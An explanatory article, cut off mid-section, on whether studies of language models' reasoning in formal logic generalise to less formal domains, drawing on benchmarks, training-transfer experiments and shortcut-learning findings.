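# Do findings about language models' reasoning in formal logic carry over to less formal domains?

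## Propositional logic, looser domains, and two questions about transfer

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can also work through problems in several steps, and researchers often test this ability with problems in formal logic. Logic is a formal domain, meaning that its statements and rules are specified so fully that a program can decide whether an answer is right. Most reasoning that people care about is less formal. A diagnosis or a legal argument depends on what words mean, on rules that have exceptions, and on unstated facts. It is therefore uncertain whether findings about models in logic also hold in such domains, and whether a model that improves at logic improves at anything else.

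### A problem in propositional logic

Propositional logic is the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if-then". It treats a simple statement such as "it is raining" as a block without parts, and studies what follows from the joining words alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* illustrates it with a small detective story, which in a shortened version has three premises:

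1. There was cat fur or dog fur at the scene.
2. If there was dog fur at the scene, Officer Thompson had an allergy attack.
3. Officer Thompson did not have an allergy attack.

Does it follow that there was cat fur? An argument is valid, meaning that its premises entail its conclusion, when no combination of true and false makes every premise true and the conclusion false. We can check this with a truth table, which lists all the combinations. Let C stand for "there was cat fur", D for "there was dog fur" and A for "Thompson had an attack".

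| C | D | A | C or D | if D then A | not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | false |
| true | true | false | true | false | true |
| true | false | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | true |

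(An if-then statement counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, a convention that people don't always follow in everyday speech.) Only the fourth row makes all three premises true, and C is also true in that row, so the argument is valid. It would still be valid if the story were about submarines or used nonsense words, because the table depends only on whether each block is true or false.

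Each additional simple statement doubles the number of rows, so twenty statements need more than a million rows. But the number is always finite, and filling in the rows takes no insight. Propositional logic is therefore decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can always finish with the correct answer.

People usually reason by proof, a chain of small steps that each follow from what came before, rather than by truth table. Dog fur would have caused an attack and there was no attack, so there was no dog fur. This step is called modus tollens. There was cat fur or dog fur, so ruling out dog fur means there was cat fur, by disjunctive syllogism. The encyclopedia's full story adds the premise that if there was cat fur, then Macavity is responsible for the crime. Concluding that he is responsible takes one more step, modus ponens. The number of steps that a reasoner must chain together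 is the proof depth, which is two for the short story and three for the full one.

A program can check a proof line by line as well as the final answer, which matters because a model that guesses "yes" or "no" is right half the time. To catch models that reach the right answer through a bad inference, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a stripped-down notation, and their checker identified the first real error in each.

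### What a checker can decide as the rules loosen

Suppose premise 2 said instead that every officer who comes near dog fur has an allergy attack. Propositional logic treats that sentence as a single unit and cannot connect it to Thompson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) gives the example "all men are mortal, and Socrates is a man". The word "and" alone licenses the conclusion "Socrates is a man", while "Socrates is mortal" also depends on the word "all". First-order logic adds names, properties, relations, "all" and "some". This makes it more expressive, meaning that it can state and prove more, but it is no longer decidable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts, that no algorithm can decide for every first-order sentence whether it is valid. A program can still check any proof it is given,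 and a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid conclusion, but if the conclusion is invalid, the search may never stop.

Test designers usually avoid this problem by keeping the world small. In a police force of five, a claim about "every officer" becomes five statements joined by "and", a claim about "some officer" becomes five joined by "or", and truth tables work again. For this reason, *INDUCTION* (2026), a test in which models must find a first-order formula that fits given examples, uses four predicates and small finite worlds. It warns that its results are not a claim about first-order reasoning in general and that richer vocabularies may bring out other kinds of failure.

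"May" and "must" cause a different problem. "Two plus two is four" and "someone is reading an encyclopedia article" can both be true, but only the sum is *necessarily* true, so the truth of "necessarily p" does not depend on the truth of p alone. Modal logic handles this with a set of possible situations, or worlds, and a relation that determines which worlds are possible from which. Something must be true if it is true in every world that is possible from the actual one. The argument "there was cat fur, therefore it must be the case that there may have been cat fur" is valid if the relation always runs both ways, because the actual world, where there was cat fur, is then possible from every world that is possible from it. If the relation can run one way only, the argument is invalid.

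Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, built pairs of problems of this sort. The two problems in a pair have the same premises and conclusion but differ in one stated rule about the worlds, and automated provers confirmed that their correct answers are opposite. For the 160 pairs at the core of the test, every "invalid" verdict also came with a counterexample of two or three worlds. So the checker still works, provided that someone specifies which "must" is meant. Ordinary speakers leave that to context. "Two and two must make four" implies that they do, but "Thompson must file a report" does not imply that Thompson files one.

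The allergy rule in the story is also too strict to be realistic. A real one would be "people with a dog allergy have attacks near dog fur", with exceptions allowed. If we then learn that Thompson took an antihistamine that morning, we can no longer infer "no dog fur" from "no attack", even though every original premise still holds. This cannot happen in classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Default reasoning is not monotonic, because it draws conclusions that normally hold but that new information can overturn.

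Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on twenty patterns of default reasoning. One has the same form as the Thompson step: adults have driving licences, Mary has none, so presumably Mary is not an adult. GPT-4 accepted that inference and Mixtral 8x7B rejected it. In another pattern, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and the expected response is to conclude nothing about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A program can compute what follows within a chosen system of default logic, but it cannot show that the system was the right choice. Kirkpatrick and Sterken marked the models against expert judgment, which people in psychological experiments often don't follow, and took no stand on whether people ought to follow it.

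Ordinary prose is less formal still, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. For most readers, "Dog fur always sets Thompson off, and he was fine all evening" settles the case, because they assume without noticing that Thompson was at the scene. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a children's worksheet. The text explains that the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and the reader must judge whether it does so because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A logic solver returns "unknown", since the text implies neither answer. A child who knows that white surfaces reflect sunlight says no. The paper's remedy is to have a language model propose missing facts until the solver can answer yes or no. The solver's deductions are sound, but the proposed facts are only as reliable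 as the model's sense of what is obvious, and no proof checker can verify them.

Finally, some questions call for judgment, such as how heavily the fur should weigh against Macavity, or whether the police treated him fairly. A program could catch a contradiction or a misquoted witness in the reply, but it has nothing to compare the judgment itself with. This gives experimenters a practical reason to avoid such questions. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew on a question collection that covers law, economics and the humanities as well as science, but kept only multiple-choice science questions with a single correct answer.

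### Findings that generalise and skills that transfer

"Does logic carry over?" can mean two things. The first is whether a finding generalises, meaning that researchers get the same result, such as a pattern of failures or a ranking of models, when they repeat a test in another domain. The second is whether a skill transfers, meaning that training in one domain changes performance in another that wasn't included in the training.

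Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, offer an example of the former. They had one model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols and a second model try to recover the expression, then checked the result with software. Across sixteen models, at least 73.6% of the failures came from the writing and the rest from the reading. They then repeated the experiment on fourteen of the models with formulas of propositional logic, which the writer had to disguise as a short scenario about, for example, safety regulations. Average accuracy fell from 14.9% to 8.7%, but the ranking of the models as writers stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order). The ranking of the readers was less stable, at 0.69, mostly because Microsoft's Phi-4 dropped from third in arithmetic to last in logic. The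 agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the models range from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5, and large models do better than small ones at most tasks.

That comparison involved no training, but Yang and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and a mixed set of puzzles. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which every islander either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out who is who. Training on these alone raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, from 36.4% to 60.6%. That gain of 24.2 points almost equals the 25.7 points from training on mathematics. Mathematics training helped little with logic, raising the logic score from 21.3% to 30.3%, while logic training raised it to 97.7%.

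The same experiment shows that findings can generalise across domains without skills transferring between them, and vice versa. In all four domains, training on a domain's own problems gave the largest gain, so that finding generalised. Yet mathematics training raised the puzzle score only from 2.1% to 5.9%, so little skill transferred. Someone who looked only at the logic test would conclude that training on other subjects helps little. That conclusion doesn't generalise to mathematics, because skill from other subjects did transfer there. These results are for one small model, and the sizes of the gains may well differ for others.

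Psychologists have argued about transfer in people for over a century. They call transfer between closely related domains near transfer, and transfer between loosely related ones far transfer. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* gives geometry to calculus as an example of near transfer and chess to mathematics as an example of far transfer, which it describes as rare. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that the debate had made little progress because researchers were comparing unlike things. They proposed nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from the old one. *A Special Issue Introduction* lists the six that concern context: knowledge domain, physical setting, time, purpose, social setting and modality. On this view, it is misguided to give a single figure for the size of far transfer. The warning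 applies to language models too. Going from puzzles about three islanders to puzzles about eight changes very little, going from islanders to algebra changes the subject but keeps a checkable answer, and going from islanders to a legal opinion changes the subject and removes the checkable answer.

### How training can change a score

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, like the two steps about the fur. Models can produce one after seeing a few worked examples, or just after being told to think step by step. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought by default.

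Two training methods recur in the experiments. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it generates answers and earns a reward when a program finds one correct, so the method depends heavily on domains where a program can check answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) compares the two methods by training models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. On MATH-500, which the training did not include, the original model solved 13% of the problems, the SFT model 55% and the RLVR models 65%. The paper credits the transfer to the reinforcement stage, but SFT had already produced most of the gain on this test.

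Training may raise a model's score without teaching it anything new, by bringing out an ability it already had from pretraining, the initial phase in which it learns from general text. This is called elicitation, and Yang and colleagues hypothesize that it happened in their own experiments. They think their model's pretraining data probably contained a lot of mathematics and few logic puzzles, so almost any further training could have improved its mathematics.

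One way to test this is to give a model many attempts at each problem. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT and reinforcement learning on puzzles alone. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of olympiad-level math problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 16% to 36%. This share should have risen much less if training had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Training may still have elicited an ability the model already had, since an ability that appears once in a thousand tries would probably not show up in 32.

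### Kinds of evidence

Researchers don't need to train a model to test whether a finding generalises. They can change a problem's topic or wording while keeping its logical form. If the answers change, something besides the form must be responsible. They can also repeat a whole test under different rules, as Suau and colleagues did, which shows whether a result recurs but usually doesn't explain why.

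To test for skill transfer, researchers have to train a model in one domain and test it in another. A gain may still have causes other than better reasoning, such as the model learning to end its answers in the format the grading program requires. A good experiment therefore includes a comparison run that would show the same gain if one of those other causes were responsible.

Other researchers test whether a model uses the same internal components for a logic puzzle and an everyday "if" by switching those components off and checking whether both abilities suffer. Shared components would help to explain why a failure recurs across domains, but training in one domain could still have no effect on performance in the other. The easiest evidence to gather is a comparison of published scores. If models that do well at logic also do well at law, both tasks may draw on a common ability, or the better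 models may just be larger and have had more training of every kind.

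## What makes a formal domain a good testbed

*Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (Xia, Atrey and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Boolean logic, also called propositional logic, to study machine reasoning much as biologists use the roundworm *C. elegans* to study nerves and development. The worm is simple enough to map cell by cell, and biologists have learned a great deal from it. Boolean logic also has few parts, yet its worst cases are hard. It has practical advantages that most subjects lack, too. Whether results from it hold in medicine or law is a separate question.

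### Fresh problems and exact checks

Xia and colleagues trained models to write proofs in a small fragment of propositional logic whose only connective is "if-then". Each line of a proof must be a premise, an instance of one of two axioms, or the result of applying modus ponens to earlier lines, and a program checks every line. This kind of proof system, called a Hilbert system, has so few rules that its proofs are easy to check but notoriously hard for people to follow.

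The problem generator works backwards from a randomly chosen goal. It picks another formula f and derives the goal by modus ponens from f and "if f then goal". It then derives those two formulas in the same way, and the formulas it hasn't derived when it stops become the premises. Every problem therefore comes with a correct proof, and researchers can generate unlimited new problems to test a model on ones it can't have seen in training. They can also disguise a problem by replacing a letter throughout with a longer formula, which leaves the structure of the proof intact.

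After training on 9,000 such proofs with disguises, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote correct proofs for 98% of new problems at depth 7, 66% at depth 10 and 32% at depth 13. Without disguises, the figures were 78%, 40% and 28%. GPT-4o, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 67%, 48% and 26%. With 50 test problems at each depth, differences of a few points mean little, but accuracy clearly falls as depth increases.

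Researchers can also change one kind of difficulty at a time. Xia and colleagues varied proof depth from 4 to 28 while keeping the formulas simple, then fixed the depth at 7 and made the formulas more complicated. The disguises helped more with complicated formulas than with deep proofs, a difference that a test mixing the two would not have shown. ScaleLogic, a problem generator used in reinforcement-learning experiments, also lets researchers control depth and expressiveness separately.

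Logic problems can also be written to require no knowledge of the world. Remembered mathematics can take the place of reasoning, as an example from Arkoudas and Batzoglou shows. A model must decide whether two colours are enough to colour the dots in a network so that no two linked dots match. If it remembers that this is possible exactly when the network has no loops of odd length, it may be able to answer immediately. Their own test, ProofGrid, instead uses formulas whose letters stand for nothing.

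ProofGrid also checks the steps. To show why this matters, Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) of solutions to 455 olympiad-level problems. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, and for DeepSeek R1 the figure was zero. Those models are now out of date, but if a newer model reached the right answer through faulty steps, a test that checks only answers would still miss it.

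### Proofs in an unfamiliar language

ProofGrid has 15 tasks, in which models write proofs, check them, restore hidden parts or fill gaps. Most use NDL, a small language for natural deduction. In this style of proof, one can assume something, see what follows, and then drop the assumption. A full description of NDL fits in the prompt.

Many mathematicians already write machine-checked proofs in Lean, so a new language needs some justification. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that Lean, with its thousands of ready-made lemmas and commands, is too large to explain in a prompt, and that a model can use it well only after seeing a lot of it in training. A Lean test therefore partly measures how much Lean the model has seen. One Lean command can also stand for thousands of elementary steps, which makes proof depth hard to define. Any model can write English, but no known algorithm can reliably tell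 correct English proofs from incorrect ones.

The drawback of an unfamiliar language is that models make mistakes that have little to do with logic. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct strategy in English, then went wrong near the start of the formal proof because it grouped "p and q and r" from the left, although the prompt specified grouping from the right. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore scored proofs twice, once with a strict checker and once with a lenient one that repairs such slips but still rejects inferences that don't follow. The average score was 19 points higher with the lenient checker.

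They also gave the models 200 problems in a Hilbert system whose only connectives are "not" and "if-then". These problems were shorter and easier on average than the natural-deduction ones. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs for six of the 24 models.

| Model | Natural deduction, strict | Natural deduction, lenient | Hilbert system, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 71 |
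| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21 | 60 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 2 |

The two proof systems prove the same theorems, yet Claude Opus 4.5 drops from a tie for first place in one to a tie for fifth in the other. So a score for "propositional logic" depends heavily on which proof rules the testers chose, and "depth 13" means little unless we know the proof system. These models date from early 2026 at the latest, and newer ones may well do better.

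Arkoudas and Batzoglou regard many of the slips as failures of near transfer, because NDL has few rules, its brackets and semicolons resemble those of languages that models know well, and the prompt includes examples. But they acknowledge that even a brilliant logician would make mistakes on a first attempt at a new notation.

A more troubling result is that, on a harder proof-writing task, models often rejected steps from their own proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked each model, separately, whether each step it had written followed. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with a stability index of 0.62, which they interpret as a nearly 40% chance that a proof conflicts with the model's own judgments. This overstates the chance, because the index includes a logarithmic penalty that exaggerates small amounts of conflict. Without the penalty, the chance is about 20% for GPT-5.2 and 54% for GPT-5.

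Arkoudas and Batzoglou's doubts about natural language go beyond the lack of a checker. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the adjectives mean, but "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. Most people would conclude from "some students managed to pass" that some failed, although the sentence could be true if everyone passed. Test designers usually settle such cases by asking annotators, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou call "entailment by democracy". That is reasonable for studying how people use language, but a model could score well on such a test by copying common fallacies. Many logic tests try to avoid this by using stock sentences such as "Big people are rough", but Arkoudas and Batzoglou question whether those count as natural language.

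These are good reasons to use symbols, but they also show how much ProofGrid leaves out. According to the paper, inferences in ordinary language tend to be short and depend on nuance, common sense and assumptions that new information can overturn. A model could be excellent at long symbolic proofs and still be poor at inferences of this kind.

### One score, several skills

Even within logic, "reasoning" covers several abilities. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tests three of them separately. In symbolization, the model translates a sentence into a formula. In validity assessment, it identifies which of six conclusions follow from some premises. In countermodel construction, it must show that an argument is invalid by describing a small world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, the argument "all raths are uffish, Zindle is uffish, therefore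 Zindle is a rath" is shown to be invalid by a world of two uffish things, where only one is a rath and Zindle is the other.

The problems use first-order logic with only two variables, which keeps it decidable, and the automated solver Z3 checks the formulas and the worlds. GPT-4o scored 87% on validity and 10% on countermodels, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96% and 13%. The validity scores alone would overstate how well these models have mastered the subject. Rabern and colleagues suspect that they rely on surface patterns.

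There are two reasons to be cautious about that. First, countermodels require a strict output format, which may explain some of the failures, according to the paper. However, 72.7% of the wrong answers were well formed but didn't defeat the argument, usually because they made a premise false. Second, Qwen3-32B scored 97% on validity, 85% on symbolization and 89% on countermodels. It is a reasoning model whose chains of thought were on average 7.5 times as long as the other models', so the gap between the skills may occur only in models that reason briefly.

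Half of the symbolization and validity problems are in English, and half use invented words in the style of Lewis Carroll. Average validity scores were almost the same, at 81.1% in English and 82.8% in the invented vocabulary. So if the models rely on patterns, the patterns are probably not associations between familiar words.

Rabern and colleagues also tested whether training a model on one skill improves the others. In principle it should, since one way to judge an argument is to translate it into formulas and look for a countermodel. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 symbolization problems, which raised its symbolization score by 80.7 points, left its countermodel score unchanged and lowered its validity score by 4.3. Training on countermodels raised the countermodel score by 15.7 points and lowered validity by 6.4. Training on both raised the countermodel score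 by 25.6 points, but validity still fell by 5.7. This was one round of training on a small model, so it doesn't rule out transfer in larger ones. But if training on one kind of logic textbook exercise can fail to improve performance on another, we shouldn't assume that it will improve legal reasoning.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

An exact checker confirms that an answer meets the stated conditions, but those conditions may not fully capture what the tester had in mind. In *INDUCTION*, a model must write a formula that picks out the labelled objects in each of several small worlds. The generator adds a world only if it rules out at least one wrong formula from a pool of about 1,500. Even so, models often found long formulas that fitted the given worlds case by case. GPT-5.4's correct formulas also worked in 92.6% of new worlds when they were about as short as the intended formula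 or shorter, but in only 24.8% when they were longer. The gap remained between compact and bloated solutions to the same problem, so it can't be explained only by harder problems needing longer formulas.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found a more serious case, in which a model passed an apparently thorough test without learning to reason. They used a set of very easy logic problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts, such as "Alice is kind" and "Alice is tired", and some rules, such as "if kind, then patient" and "if patient and tired, then quiet", and asks whether a further statement follows, such as "Alice is quiet". The adjectives come from a list of 150 and serve only as labels. A problem uses between 5 and 30 of them, has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and takes at most six steps to solve. No rule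 contains "or" or "not", so a solver can always find the answer by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the results to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. Van den Broeck (2024), in *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, estimates that there are about 10<sup>360</sup> possible problems, far too many for a model to memorise the answers.

The model was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which answered true or false without writing out any steps. Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT could do the task by working out a set of internal weights by hand. With these weights, the first layer reads the problem and each later layer applies the rules once. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps. The proof left open whether training would lead BERT to a procedure that works as well.

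They generated problems in two ways. "Rule-priority" sampling picks facts and rules at random, then computes what follows. "Label-priority" sampling first sets at random which adjectives will be true of Alice, then picks facts and rules consistent with that. Both methods can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and the right way to solve a problem doesn't depend on which method produced it. Each method supplied 560,000 problems, split between training and testing. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

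| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Each model looks as though it has learned logic when tested on problems from the generator that produced its training data, but at some depths it does little better than chance on problems from the other generator. A model trained on a mixture of both did well on that mixture, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues altered label-priority sampling so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs.

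Their explanation is that BERT learned statistical features, which are properties of a problem that correlate with the answer without determining it. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules have more provable statements. In the rule-priority data, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80, so a model can do quite well by counting rules. The correlation is different in the label-priority data, so a model that relies on it makes mistakes there.

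To test this, Zhang and colleagues selected rule-priority problems so that, up to 80 rules, the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. At depth 6, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced problems, which suggests it had been using the number of rules. A model trained on balanced problems scored 68.1% on label-priority problems at depth 6, up from 57.3%, but this closes only about a quarter of the gap. The rest of the gap may come from other features, such as the number of facts or the average rule length, but the experiment doesn't show this directly.

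Removing all such features is impractical. Balancing the number of rules alone meant generating ten times as many problems and discarding most of them. Features also predict the answer better in combination. When a problem has 15 facts, the answer is "true" 90.8% of the time. If it also has exactly 58 rules with a certain average length, the figure rises to 99.1%. Balancing that one combination would take more than 55 times as many problems.

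The features follow from monotonicity, a property that classical logic has and default reasoning lacks, rather than from careless design. In default reasoning, rules have exceptions, so an extra rule can block a conclusion as well as support one. A model that had learned to treat a long list of rules as a sign that the conclusion holds would probably make different mistakes there, so findings about its errors in formal logic might not carry over.

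SimpleLogic has exact answers, an endless supply of new problems, adjustable depth and no need for world knowledge, but the BERT experiment didn't check the reasoning steps. The experiment also shows that new problems aren't enough if they come from the same generator as the training data. Xia and colleagues also tested their Llama models on problems from the same generator as their training data, but they required full proofs, which makes their results less exposed to this objection.

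### Learning "not" one case at a time

A later experiment, reported in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025), trained small networks to find a satisfying assignment, a choice of true or false for each letter that makes a given formula true. For "not a, and either b or c", one solution is to make a false and b true. The researchers began with an existing set of a million formulas, in which the longer part was usually on the same side. Networks trained on these lost at least 25% of their accuracy on mirror-image formulas, so the researchers rebalanced the set to remove this superficial pattern. They then left deliberate gaps in the training data.

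They then made seven versions of the training data, each with one pattern missing. In one version, "not" was never applied to an "or" formula. Where they could, they rewrote formulas into equivalent ones instead of deleting them, so "not (a or b)" became "not a and not b". The networks were therefore still trained on problems with the same solutions, and only the combination of symbols was new at test time.

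When no patterns were left out of its training data, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, solved about 94% of new formulas. It also coped with most gaps in that data. For example, a network that had never seen "not b" could still handle it after seeing "not" with other letters. But when the missing pattern was "not" applied to an "and", an "or" or an "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), the transformers failed on even the simplest examples. Two other types of network did better on some of these patterns, but no network trained without "not (a or b)" could solve it when it was the whole formula. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the transformers had no general concept of "not" and learned it separately for each connective.

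The largest of these networks has about 1.8 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Xia and colleagues' Llama, and BERT is also tiny by current standards. A large language model's training data surely contains "not (a or b)" many times, and retraining the model seven times without it would cost far too much. Langedijk and colleagues suggest using small networks as stand-ins for large ones, but someone would first have to show that the two solve the task in similar ways internally.

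Van den Broeck, a co-author of Zhang and colleagues' paper, argued in 2024 that bigger transformers wouldn't solve the problem it describes, since the small one was already 99% accurate. Presumably he meant that training does little to change a model's method once the model makes almost no errors on its training problems. He also previewed a result in which training a model that started with the perfect hand-made weights made it unlearn the correct procedure.

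In later results on ProofGrid's basic proof-writing task, the best models wrote correct proofs for 99% of the problems under lenient scoring. For half of these problems, the shortest correct proof that any model found had at least 19 lines. A model might guess a verdict by counting rules, but it can't write a 19-line proof that way, because each line has to follow from what came before. The models also hadn't trained on problems from ProofGrid's generator, so they couldn't have learned its quirks. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had found that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning grew as models got larger. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite that result but found the reverse in the newer models they tested, where the gap was smallest for the largest and best models.

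So BERT's failures are poor evidence about the best current models, but the warning about test design still applies. It matters most in training experiments, where a model can learn patterns specific to the generator that produces its problems.

### If a model fails at Boolean logic

Xia and colleagues give another reason to study Boolean logic. They argue that a model that fails at it is unlikely to succeed at more complex reasoning, because first-order, modal and temporal logic all build on it.

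A model that gets some propositional problems wrong must also get some first-order problems wrong, because every propositional problem is also a first-order problem. But those may not be the first-order problems that anyone needs to solve. Extending the argument to law or medicine requires several further assumptions.

One thing that makes a formal domain a good testbed is that the harder task it stands in for contains Boolean reasoning of similar difficulty. The trained Llama model solved nearly all problems at depth 7 and struggled at depth 13. A dispute between a landlord and a tenant might need only two or three logical steps, with most of the difficulty in deciding what counts as reasonable notice. A model that struggles at depth 13 could still handle the logic of that dispute well.

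The argument also assumes that poor logical reasoning caused the failure. Xia and colleagues used a Hilbert system, and scores on Hilbert proofs can be misleading. On ProofGrid, Claude Opus 4.5 fails at Boolean logic when it must write Hilbert proofs but has almost mastered it when it uses natural deduction. Xia and colleagues themselves suggest that the untrained Llama models scored about zero partly because a few examples weren't enough to convey the strict format.

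Finally, the model must have no way to reach the answer except by deduction. In medicine, it may reach the right diagnosis by recognising a familiar pattern of symptoms, without a chain of deductions, and it is debatable whether that counts as reasoning.

To refute the argument, we would need a model that does badly on propositional problems but well in a richer domain, on tests that require the same kind of answer and can't be solved from memory. Existing results come close but don't settle the question. GPT-4o got 87% on LogicSkills' validity problems, which use the more expressive first-order logic, but only 15% on ProofGrid's basic propositional proofs, even with lenient scoring. However, the model chose from a list in the first test and had to write proofs in the second, so the difference probably has more to do with the task than with the logic.

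OpenAI's o4-mini is a better candidate for a model that seems weak at Boolean proofs but strong at something harder. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that it reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and about 22% on a set of much harder FrontierMath problems, where teams of human mathematicians averaged about 19%. Yet on the basic propositional proofs it got 30% with strict scoring and 57% with lenient scoring. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that mathematics scores depend heavily on remembered knowledge and that abstract logic is the better measure of reasoning. They may be right, but they thereby concede that a model can fail at Boolean proofs and still do well at tasks people care about, so they give up the practical version of the argument.

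Xia and colleagues draw more careful conclusions than this argument suggests. They point out that Boolean reasoning is hard in general, so any method should do worse as proofs get deeper, and the decline doesn't show that a model can't reason. They also describe Boolean logic as a convenient setting for experiments and list what everyday reasoning adds to it, including terms like "for all", "yesterday" and "possible", as well as common-sense facts.

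### Validity within the testbed and beyond it

In psychology, construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. (This is a different sense of "validity" from the one that applies to arguments.) For logic tests, the narrow question is whether a high score shows that the model can reason in this formal domain, and the wider one is whether it shows anything about the model's reasoning elsewhere.

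Better test design can answer the narrow question of whether a model reasons soundly within a formal domain. Zhang and colleagues exposed BERT's reliance on statistical shortcuts by testing it on problems from a second generator, *INDUCTION* exposes overfitted formulas by testing them on new worlds, and ProofGrid's checker catches invalid steps even when the final answer is correct. None of this directly answers the wide question of whether findings carry over to less formal domains, because even a flawless test of propositional proof covers only propositional proof.

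Improving a test in the narrow sense can even make the wide question harder to answer. Rabern and colleagues left out richer logics and naturally occurring sentences so that a solver could check everything, and they warn that their results may not generalise to more expressive systems. *INDUCTION* has no arithmetic, no names for particular objects and no background theory, and its target formulas come from about 200 templates, which its author acknowledges may bias the results. Each restriction makes a failure easier to interpret but also removes something that a doctor or a lawyer has to deal with.

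## Experiments that keep the logic and change the wording

Test designers take the meaning out of logic problems so that a program can check the answers. Researchers can test whether removing the meaning changes the results by keeping a problem's logical form and varying only its words. Here is one deduction in three versions (∧ means "and", → means "if-then").

| Version | Facts | Rule | Conclusion |
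|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful words | Lisa is Alice's sister. Alice is Bob's mother. | If x is y's sister and y is z's mother, then x is z's aunt. | Lisa is Bob's aunt. |
| Nonsense words | Lisa is Alice's fep. Alice is Bob's kleeg. | If x is y's fep and y is z's kleeg, then x is z's norp. | Lisa is Bob's norp. |
| Bare symbols | r1(e1, e2). r2(e2, e3). | r1(x, y) ∧ r2(y, z) → r3(x, z) | r3(e1, e3) |

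The conclusion follows in the same way in all three versions. But anyone who knows what an aunt is can answer the first version, and only that one, without looking at the rule. A content effect is a change in a reasoner's answer caused by the topic or plausibility of the statements when the logical form stays the same.

### Symbols in place of family words

The aunt example comes from Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*. They generated ten family trees of 26 people each and gave models the basic facts (who is whose parent, who is female) and rules for 28 further relations. The models had to judge whether statements such as "Lisa is Bob's aunt" were true, and half of them were false. In the symbolic version, codes such as r1 and r2 replaced the names of the relations. The table shows the percentage of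 statements the models judged correctly, with the range across prompts.

| Model | Family words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.5–67.2 | 52.6–55.7 |
| GPT-4 | 79.2–91.1 | 67.6–71.1 |

Symbols took ChatGPT nearly to chance, while GPT-4 stayed well above it. The loss was larger when the models had to work out a general rule from examples. GPT-4 found about 53% of the rules with family words and 9% with symbols. (A conventional rule-learning program found 57%.)

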